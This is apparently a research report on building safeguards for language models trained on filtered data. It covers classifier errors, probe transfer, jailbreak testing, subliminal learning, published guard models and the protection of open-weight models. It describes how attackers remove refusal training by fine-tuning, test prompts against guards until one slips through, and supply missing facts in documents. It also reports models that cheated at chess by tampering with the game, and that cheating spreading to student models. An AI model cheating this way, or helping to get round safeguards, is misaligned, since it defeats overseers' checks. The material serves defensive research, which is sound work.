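Even a change of style can make a classifier miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four classifiers on answers that a language model had rewritten as stories. The rewriting made almost no difference to human judgements, but the share of harmful answers missed rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points for three of the classifiers. Rewriting the answers as bullet points slightly improved accuracy.

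A classifier built from the release model itself would judge familiar writing, but it may not be the safer choice. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, Fanar 2 agreed with human labels on 65.6% of another model's answers but only 38.3% of its own. A second model did best on its own answers, so these results don't establish a general rule.

None of these studies used a model trained on filtered data, so they show that a change of model can cause errors, but not how many errors filtering would add. In any case, the developer can remedy such errors fairly simply by including answers from the release model in the classifier's training data and testing the classifier on more of them before the release.

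### Fluent but false answers

Filtering also changes what the release model writes. Rathi and Radford's filtered models sometimes gave fluent but false answers to health questions. Removing whole documents, the usual method, damaged the relevance and coherence of answers less than token filtering did, so fluent mistakes may be more common in models filtered this way.

The right label for confident but useless instructions for making a weapon depends on what the classifier is for. Flagging them does little harm if the classifier is meant to block misuse, and it alerts the developer to a user who wanted working instructions. But a classifier used to measure how dangerous the release model is should count them as harmless. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for methods of grading harm, counts useless and irrelevant answers as non-harmful and warns that borderline cases are easy to misclassify.

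How safety is defined can matter more than which classifier is used. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested five existing guard models on new labels for whether a whole exchange was safe. Their F1 scores were 0.11 to 0.60 before training on those labels and 0.65 to 0.81 after. Classifiers that saw only the prompt had a precision of 0.46 to 0.49, so more than half of the exchanges they would have blocked were safe. This share would probably be higher with a filtered model, because more harmful prompts would get useless answers.

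A filtered model's most dangerous answers are likely to be those it writes with a document in its prompt. These answers may borrow the document's wording and could look quite different from those an unfiltered model writes from memory. A classifier trained only on the safeguard model's answers might therefore do worst on these answers. To avoid this, the developer could put relevant documents in the prompt of a helpful-only version of the release model, collect its answers and use the safeguard model to label them.

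### More false alarms when harm is rare

Successful filtering also makes a classifier look worse than it is. Consider an illustrative classifier that catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If a share $s$ of all answers is harmful, the share of alarms that are correct, known as the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,s}{0.95\,s + 0.001\,(1-s)}$$

Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful without filtering, and 1 in 10,000 with it. Out of a million answers, the classifier would produce these results:

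| | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful answers caught | 950 | 95 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 999 | 1,000 |
| Alarms that are correct | 49% | 9% |

The classifier is equally good in both cases. The filter has removed nine tenths of the harmful answers, while the number of false alarms has stayed the same. Human reviewers would have about 1,100 alarms to check instead of 1,950, but more than nine in ten would be false.

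*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) contains a real example of this effect. An automated grader made 5,000 judgements about whether an answer fell into a category of harm. Human labellers had marked only 146 of these cases, or 2.9%, as harmful. The grader caught 70 of them and wrongly flagged 233 harmless ones, so only 23% of its flags were correct. The matching prompts were harmful in 17.1% of cases. If the answers had been harmful that often, about 67% of the grader's flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

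This grader was much less accurate than the illustrative one. Of its 233 false alarms, 143 came from harmless text that contained language associated with harm, such as words about violence or offers of support in a crisis.

A developer who judged the classifier by its precision might make it less sensitive or stop using it, and would then miss more of the few dangerous answers that remain. A better measure for comparing classifiers is the share of harmful answers each one catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, on a test set with many harmful answers. The safeguard model can help write this set, because the release model would produce very few harmful answers unaided.

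### Moving a probe between models

A probe's score is a weighted sum of a model's activations at some layer, plus a constant. The weights only make sense for the model they came from, because separately trained models arrange their activations differently. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared probes for harmful answers in models from four families and found that the probes' weight vectors were almost exactly at right angles to each other, although each probe worked well on its own model.

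To move a probe, researchers run ordinary text through both models and fit a map between their activations. If $h_U$ and $h_F$ are the activations of the unfiltered and filtered models on the same text, the map has the form $h_U \approx M h_F + b$. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

$$w^\top h_U \approx (M^\top w)^\top h_F + w^\top b$$

The probe for the filtered model therefore has the weights $M^\top w$. Fitting the map requires no labelled examples of harm.

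Probes moved from one model to another work surprisingly well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between three models from different families. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of probes made for the new model. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used a more rigid map, a rotation fitted on only 600 sentences. Across 30 pairs of models, their probes kept 94% to 99.5% of performance on tasks such as recognising unsafe prompts.

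The results were worse when the probe had to predict the new model's behaviour. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. One type of probe scored 0.82 on the model it was trained on and 0.62 on the new one, where guessing scores 0.5. The score fell partly because the models often behaved differently on the same prompt. A probe that detects whether a request concerns viruses is therefore a better candidate for transfer than one that detects whether the model is about to comply.

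Steering directions also transfer less reliably than probes. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering directions kept between 44% and 93% of their effect. They kept less than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), directions that switch the language of a model's answers transferred well between two sizes of the same model for some languages and poorly for others. A developer who wants to steer a release model away from toxic language should probably find the direction in the release model itself.

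Developers usually have little reason to move a probe from one model to another. In four tests by Alpman and Altun, training a new probe on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model worked as well as moving an old one. They recommend retraining whenever the labelled text is still available, as it would be under the two-tier strategy. The developer can therefore use the safeguard model to produce labelled examples and train the probe directly on the release model.

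### Whether a shared base helps

A shared base model makes probes easier to reuse. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate harmful prompts from similarly worded harmless ones, such as questions about killing a person from questions about killing a Python process. He then applied the probes, unchanged and without any map, to chat and reasoning models built from the same bases.

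The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes worked about as well as before. On a second set of prompts, which the probes were not trained on, the probability of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one changed by −0.015 to +0.053. That probability does not depend on the alarm threshold, so the developer may still need to adjust the threshold for each new model.

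The probes also responded partly to the appearance of harm. They flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. On the second set, they outperformed a text-only classifier by as little as 0.03 for some models. A probe with this weakness would not help much in separating dangerous virology from routine virology.

Other evidence on shared bases is mixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship worked almost as well when moved between base and post-trained models, as long as they read activations from the text itself. But in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, probes for harmful answers scored near-perfectly on two chat models and only about 0.7 on the corresponding base models. Those probes were moved from chat to base models, the opposite direction from the ones Tsatsos tested, and probably relied on a signal that safety training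 had strengthened.

In a branched pair, the release model and the safeguard model both descend from the filtered base. These results suggest that a probe could be moved between them fairly easily, though nobody in these studies tried it with two models trained on different subjects after branching. Sadeghi and Becker found that their maps, fitted on neutral text, were less accurate on text about the concepts they were studying, so a map between a filtered and an unfiltered model might be least accurate on the filtered subject.

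Whatever map is used, a moved probe is still a linear probe on the release model's activations, so it can't do better than the best linear probe for that model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a probe could not easily distinguish neurology from infectious disease in the small filtered models. If that distinction is missing from the activations, a probe from an unfiltered model won't restore it.

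The developer could instead run each conversation through the safeguard model and apply the probe to that model's activations. The probe could then draw on the extra knowledge, but it would lose the main advantage of probes, which is that they use activations already computed by the model answering the user. Running a second large model on every conversation would take a lot of compute, so this only seems practical for conversations already flagged by a check that needs less.

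### Failed attacks and missing knowledge

Some prompts that get past one model's refusals also work on other models, but many do not. A prompt that works on the safeguard model is therefore worth trying on the release model, but its success rate on the first is not a good estimate of its success rate on the second. Research cited by Tsatsos found that how a model computes refusals depends on the post-training method. Attacks would probably carry over best if the developer post-trained both models the same way. A helpful-only safeguard model is poorly suited to testing these attacks because it has no refusals to get past.

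A failed attack on a filtered model is harder to interpret because the model may have refused, or it may have complied but lacked the knowledge to help. Work on other languages shows that testers can easily confuse the two. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four small and medium-sized models. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

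In the same study, refusals made up 70.1% of the non-harmful answers to English requests, but only 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages, where failures were more common. A tester who counted every non-harmful answer as a refusal would have overestimated how well the safety training worked. Filtering raises the same measurement problem, although the analogy isn't exact because a model that struggles with Hindi may still know the relevant facts.

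The distinction matters because an attacker can put the missing facts in the prompt, which worked on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. A model that fails through ignorance has no other protection once it has the right document. The developer should therefore run every attack twice, once with the question alone and once with a document that contains the answer:

| Question alone | With the document | Likely explanation |
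|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The refusal held, or the model could not use the document |
| Fails | Succeeds | Only the missing knowledge prevented harm |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The attack works and the filter left enough knowledge |

The developer can separate the two explanations in the top row by giving the same document to a helpful-only version of the release model. If that version answers well, the refusal probably stopped the attack. If it also fails, the test provides little evidence about refusals.

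The same applies to dangerous-capability evaluations. The questions and marking schemes carry over unchanged, but the developer should also run the tests with relevant papers or a search tool available to the model. This extra testing is less necessary for toxic language, because the model rarely needs a document to produce it.

### How removed knowledge could return

Most obviously, the safeguard model can undo the filter by generating training data for the release model that contains the removed knowledge. Red-team data may include harmful answers, and even a refusal can reveal too much about the harmful subject. To reduce this risk, the developer can pair harmful prompts only with brief refusals and run all the synthetic data through the original filter.

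But filtering can't remove a signal that isn't visible in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and other researchers described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no apparent connection with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats.
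2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of these outputs.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal. It was now much more likely to name cats.

The original explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting parameters. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, training moves its parameters in a similar direction to the teacher's, so the student acquires the preference too. In the original experiments, no transfer was found when the teacher and student had different base models.

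In most later experiments, the effect is much stronger when the models share a base, but results differ on whether a shared base is necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo.

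*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which parts of a shared history matter. The experiments used small Pythia and OLMo base models and varied whether the teacher and student had the same initial parameters and pretraining data. "Different data" means a different order in the Pythia experiments and a different corpus in the OLMo experiments. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student and, in those cases, the median percentage-point increase in the probability of naming the animal.

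| Teacher and student | Pythia: share of runs | Pythia: increase | OLMo: share of runs | OLMo: increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial parameters, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial parameters, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, but it was much weaker when the models differed in any of these ways. Tang and colleagues also found strong transfer between checkpoints, or saved copies, from different points late in one model's pretraining.

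The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained students with low-rank adapters, but not when they updated all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its training system prompt, but in 12.9% with an empty one, close to the original rate of 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia when they updated all the parameters, so a developer shouldn't assume that full fine-tuning prevents it.

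### Skills, bad habits and branched pairs

A fondness for cats is harmless, and a model can already express it. To test whether a new ability could also pass through unrelated text, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this, and no other text could have contained the network's outputs.

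They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to ordinary requests, after removing digits and words related to the task. The student explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. A student trained on the text alone learned the format of the answers but could not predict the answers themselves.

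An existing skill was easier to transfer through ordinary text. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, did not improve.

These results justify some caution about weapons knowledge, but not much alarm. The student partly learned one artificial function under favourable conditions, whereas making a pathogen requires many separate facts. Facts written openly in the training data are probably a greater risk.

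Harmful tendencies may transfer between models more easily than knowledge. Dubiński and colleagues trained student models on number sequences from a teacher model that cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Earlier work transferred malicious personas in a similar way. Even through data that looks harmless, a helpful-only safeguard model could conceivably pass on its willingness to comply, and a model trained heavily on toxic text could pass on its hostility. These experiments did not test either case.

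Branching creates the conditions in which subliminal learning is strongest, because the two models share their initial parameters and all their training up to the point where they separate. A developer who trains the models separately can give them different initial parameters and shuffle the data differently, which takes almost no extra work. This would weaken the effect but might not remove it, because the models' corpora would still overlap heavily.

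Using a different base model is much less protective if the developer distils the release model from the safeguard model's token probabilities instead of its text. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with the teacher's token probabilities, preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs built from the same model did not consistently transfer them better.

The simplest precaution is to use the safeguard model for classifiers, labels and tests, and to have a different model write the release model's training data. It does not matter if a classifier that stays in-house picks up some dangerous knowledge. If the safeguard model does write training data, the developer should repeat the knowledge and refusal tests afterwards, and compare the release model with a copy trained on similar data from a filtered model.

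### The missing end-to-end test

None of the studies discussed here uses an unfiltered model to build a safeguard and then tests that safeguard with a filtered model. Rathi and Radford come close by testing refusals and probes on filtered models, but they did not use an unfiltered model to build safeguards for them. The work on guard models, probes and subliminal learning covers individual steps, mostly with models whose data had not been filtered for this purpose.

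A direct test would compare several ways of building the same classifier:

1. Train two models that are identical except for the filter, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and make a third by training a copy of the filtered model on the removed text.
2. Have a helpful-only version of each model write the same number of training examples, and use them to fine-tune a classifier from that model. Build one more classifier from the filtered model, giving it the removed documents in its prompt while it writes the examples.
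3. Turn the filtered model into an assistant and put each classifier in front of it, along with an existing open-weight guard model for comparison.
4. Attack the assistant with and without helpful documents, and ask it harmless questions from the same field. Have experts decide which answers would really help an attacker.
5. Compare how many harmful answers each classifier catches at the same rate of false alarms.

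The researchers should run the test separately for toxic language and for a dangerous subject, since the results could easily differ. They could use medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject, treating one branch as forbidden and the rest as harmless. They could also fine-tune copies of the assistant on red-team data from each model to see whether removed knowledge or unwanted behaviour comes back.

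The test would need a lot of answers. Reliably telling a classifier that catches 90% of harmful answers from one that catches 95% takes roughly 430 harmful answers per classifier. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 100,000 harmless answers would produce only about 100 false alarms. The expert judgements would probably be the slowest part.

The most informative comparison would be between the classifier built from the unfiltered model and the one built from the filtered model with documents in its prompt. If they performed equally well, a developer could get the same protection without training a second model.

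## What protects an open-weight model once it has been downloaded?

A downloaded model keeps only the protection in its weights. Refusal training and data filtering both shape the weights, so every copy has them, but anyone who can train the model can undo them to some extent. Classifiers are separate programs that a user can leave out, and evaluations are mostly useful before the developer publishes the model. A safeguard model is therefore much less useful for an open-weight release than for a hosted one.

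### Which safeguards reach a downloaded copy

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Stephen Casper, Kyle O'Brien and 20 other researchers survey what can protect a model after its release. Casper and O'Brien also led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, so they have no obvious reason to understate how well filtering works.

Casper and colleagues say that classifiers can be very valuable to release alongside an open-weight model, but that a user can trivially disable them. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can run a classifier on every request. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so few people can run it at home. This gives hosts some influence over misuse of the largest models. But an attacker can look for a host that doesn't check requests, or rent processors and run the model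 privately. Whoever runs the model can also disable probes, because they are part of the software that runs it.

Every downloaded copy includes the refusal training, along with any benefit from the safeguard model's red-team data. But according to Casper and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo the effects of the best safety fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. Papers that introduce more resistant methods often report that the methods withstand training on thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred steps. An attacker may not have to do this training, because other people have already made thousands of versions of open-weight text models with the safeguards trained out. Refusal training mainly helps people who use the official version and aren't trying to get round it.

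Evaluations can stop a dangerous release, but a developer can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

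Filtering protects a downloaded model longest, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they retrained their filtered models on biology papers. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering gives durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow scientific topic or a tendency such as toxicity. A downloaded model therefore has no known lasting safeguard against producing toxic language.

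| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and probes | The developer can check every conversation | They run only if the host or user chooses |
| Refusal training | Users can't train it away without the developer's help | Dozens to hundreds of training steps can remove it |
| Evaluations | They inform the release and later changes | They inform the release, which the developer can't reverse |
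| Data filtering | Classifiers can check documents that users supply | It lasts longest, but users can supply documents unchecked |

The developer of a hosted model can use the safeguard model every day to label new attacks, retrain classifiers and search the logs for anything they missed. For an open-weight model, the developer uses it mainly to decide whether to release, as a baseline for the filter and a standard for judging jailbroken answers. If the safeguard model is ready a month after a hosted launch, it is still useful, but a month after an open-weight launch it can do little except help with the next release.

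*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviewed practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and found no common standard for when or how to release an advanced model's weights. It proposes assigning each model to one of several tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment. A safeguard model could make that assessment more accurate, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

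### Publishing the guard model too

A developer can partly make up for the missing classifier by publishing one. Meta did this in 2023 with Llama Guard, and its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the fourth version, which has 12 billion parameters, checks text and images, and runs on a single graphics processor. Google's equivalent is ShieldGemma. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* lists text versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and an image version with 4 billion, all of which users can fine-tune.

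Several other organisations now publish guards. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes these among others:

| Guard | Developer | Text model it is built on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama 2 to Llama 4 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 |
| NemotronGuard | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 |
| WildGuard | Ai2, a research institute | Mistral v0.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss |
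| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | Qwen3 |

NVIDIA and Ai2 built their guards on other companies' models. The developer of a filtered model could do the same, using a base model trained on data the developer had not filtered. This would be far cheaper than pretraining a safeguard model, but the guard would probably be weaker than one built on a leading company's best model.

Newer guards try to make finer distinctions. Qwen3Guard, also from Alibaba, has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight constitutional classifier and argues that many synthetic datasets contain too few harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. A guard trained without enough of these prompts tends to react to keywords and block legitimate users.

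Companies that build chat applications commonly run classifiers of this kind, and some hosts sell access to them. DeepInfra offers *Llama Guard 4 12B* as a separate service at $0.18 per million tokens. Checking a million exchanges of 500 tokens each would cost about $90, not counting the classifier's own instructions, so cost is unlikely to stop a company from using one. But a customer who rents an open-weight model does not automatically get a classifier with it, and has to send each message to both and decide what to do with the classifier's result.

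The adoption of safety filters was one of the subjects of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. In the proceedings, François and colleagues report that developers lack clear guidance on choosing and using these filters. Most of the filters they reviewed handled only text, and many handled only English. Filters also add delay and take up memory, which is a particular problem on smartphones.

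The proceedings distinguish between online filters, which check a live conversation, and offline filters, which a developer uses to clean training data, build test sets or review logs. Only online filters have to be fast. If a developer uses the same classifier for both, the offline check will miss whatever the online check missed. François and colleagues therefore suggest using a larger, slower model offline, such as the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma when the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard is used in production.

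This advice is sensible, and it uses part of the reasoning behind the two-tier strategy without requiring an unfiltered model. The stronger model runs in the background and helps find the weaker one's mistakes. However, the two guards in the example cover different sets of harms. Llama Guard 3 has 13 categories, including privacy and defamation, while ShieldGemma covers only sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A developer would have to fine-tune the larger guard or find another way to check the remaining categories.

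The Convening focused on accidental harm and on misuse by people with little technical skill. A published guard helps with both because it gives well-meaning companies a ready-made safeguard, but it doesn't stop an attacker who runs the model without it.

### Would a guard reveal what the filter removed?

A developer might want to publish a guard model trained on unfiltered data, since it could assess content on dangerous subjects better than the release model can. No published experiment seems to have tested whether releasing such a guard would expose the filtered knowledge, but the way developers build guards suggests that it often would.

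*Llama Guard* (2023) acknowledges that the guard is still a language model and will continue any text a user gives it. It may write unsafe things when used as a chatbot because it has no safety training for conversation, so Meta had outside contractors red-team it. The paper also says that the guard's judgement is limited by what it learned in training, especially pretraining. An unfiltered guard might therefore reveal the same knowledge that would make it better at its job.

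Fine-tuning a model into a classifier probably doesn't erase that knowledge. According to DeepInfra's description, Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down the pretrained Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model, and fine-tuning the result. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can bring hidden abilities back. An attacker could try to use such training to turn a guard model back into an assistant.

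OpenAI tested how its gpt-oss-safeguard guard models respond to harmful requests, because anyone could use the open weights as a chatbot. The guard models mostly did about as well as the original gpt-oss models. On a harder set of conversations about violent wrongdoing, however, the smaller guard model gave a safe answer 65.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the model it was built on.

OpenAI did not repeat its worst-case tests of biology and hacking on the guard models. It reasoned that the earlier results for gpt-oss still applied, because it had trained the guards without additional data on those subjects. A developer couldn't use this argument for a guard built on unfiltered data. The developer would have to test the guard like a second general-purpose release. If the guard had kept the dangerous knowledge, publishing it would defeat the purpose of filtering the first model.

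The risk is much smaller for toxic language. A guard that can write insults gives an attacker little they can't already get from other models, so a developer could publish a guard trained on hateful text without much concern. For weapons, it would be safer to publish a classifier that can only output labels. The small guard that Na released is an encoder of this type. It reads a whole text at once and returns a label, so it can't write instructions. A developer could train such a classifier on labels from the safeguard model and keep that model private.

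Even a label-only classifier can help an attacker, who can use its scores to steer another model's output, as OpenAI's researchers did with CLIP and GLIDE (filtered). This is probably less useful for weapons, since a guard may give a high score to instructions that look dangerous but don't work. A more practical danger is that attackers can test prompts against a published guard until they find wording it misses, then use that wording on any service that relies on the guard. A company therefore has a reason to keep the guard for its hosted products private, even if it publishes another one.

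### Tamper resistance, staged release and monitoring

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in protecting open-weight models, and their assessment of the existing methods is mostly discouraging.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards survive further training. Some methods train the model against simulated attacks, but each typically covers only a narrow range of attacks. The methods whose protection lasts longest tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues suggest running such methods for longer, or during pretraining, but they also say post-training may never be able to fully remove some knowledge.

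Tests of tamper resistance mostly use fine-tuning, but an attacker can also merge the model with another, remove some of its parameters or distil it into a different model. A safeguard that withstands one of these attacks can fail against another.

Staged release seems more practical. A developer can first offer the model to a small group, or let customers use and fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and watch what they do before publishing the weights. After the initial tests, a safeguard model could contribute most to an open-weight release at this stage, because its classifiers can still check traffic while the model is hosted. The developer would learn which attacks people try and which succeed. But the classifiers stop protecting the model as soon as the weights are public, so an attacker can avoid them by waiting until then.

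Some forms of partial release let the developer keep control for longer. In a split deployment, users run most of the model and the developer keeps a few layers on its own servers. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing portion of the small models tested so far, and nobody knows how much harder this is for large ones. The user's computer must also contact the server for every token, which slows the model. Another option is to release an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger than that.

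Monitoring after release can show where a model has gone, but it can't stop anyone from using it. Developers can hide a watermark in the weights to identify later copies, though ordinary changes such as compression or fine-tuning can make it undetectable. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to tell whether one descends from the other. Comparing one pair takes little computing, but mapping how the models on a site such as Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, and current methods work less well on merged or distilled models. A cryptographic proof that a developer excluded certain data from training would help others check claims about filtering, but for now producing one takes far too much computing.

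Few developers report using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded models or model families from 2025. For six of them, the developers reported choosing or filtering data for safety. Only gpt-oss's developer reported tests of malicious fine-tuning, and none reported tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies. Developers may do more than they report, and the survey predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies have little commercial reason to invest in safeguards that a determined user can eventually remove.

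### The case for publishing weights

The lack of control that makes open-weight models risky also makes them useful. An organisation can run one on its own computers without sending confidential documents to another company. It can also keep using the same version for years, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change it without warning. François and colleagues cite PAPILLON, a tool that uses a local open model to rewrite a user's question so that a more capable closed model can help without receiving private details.

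Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model directly. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek-R1 enabled independent safety research on a system close to the leading ones. Much of the evidence about filtering depends on this access. Rathi and Radford built their token filter by reading the internal activations of a Google model, which they couldn't have done through an ordinary chat service. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also lists wider red-teaming and a less concentrated market as benefits of open weights.

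Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety either. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. It concedes that some of the most disturbing incidents so far involved agents running on closed models.

The argument about defenders comes from computer security. François and colleagues quote the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which says most security experts think the benefits of publishing security tools outweigh the harms. Defenders can use the tools to find their own weaknesses, and many attackers would get them anyway. The argument is fairly persuasive for hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly, although many older systems have nobody maintaining them. It is much weaker for biology, because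 developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching a program.

Filtering preserves most of these benefits. A law firm that runs a model privately loses almost nothing if the model knows little about dangerous viruses. People who work on the filtered subject, including defenders, lose the most. Moonshot removed security material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro while arguing that open weights help organisations secure their software. A more thorough filter would have made the model less useful to attackers but also weakened that argument for releasing it.
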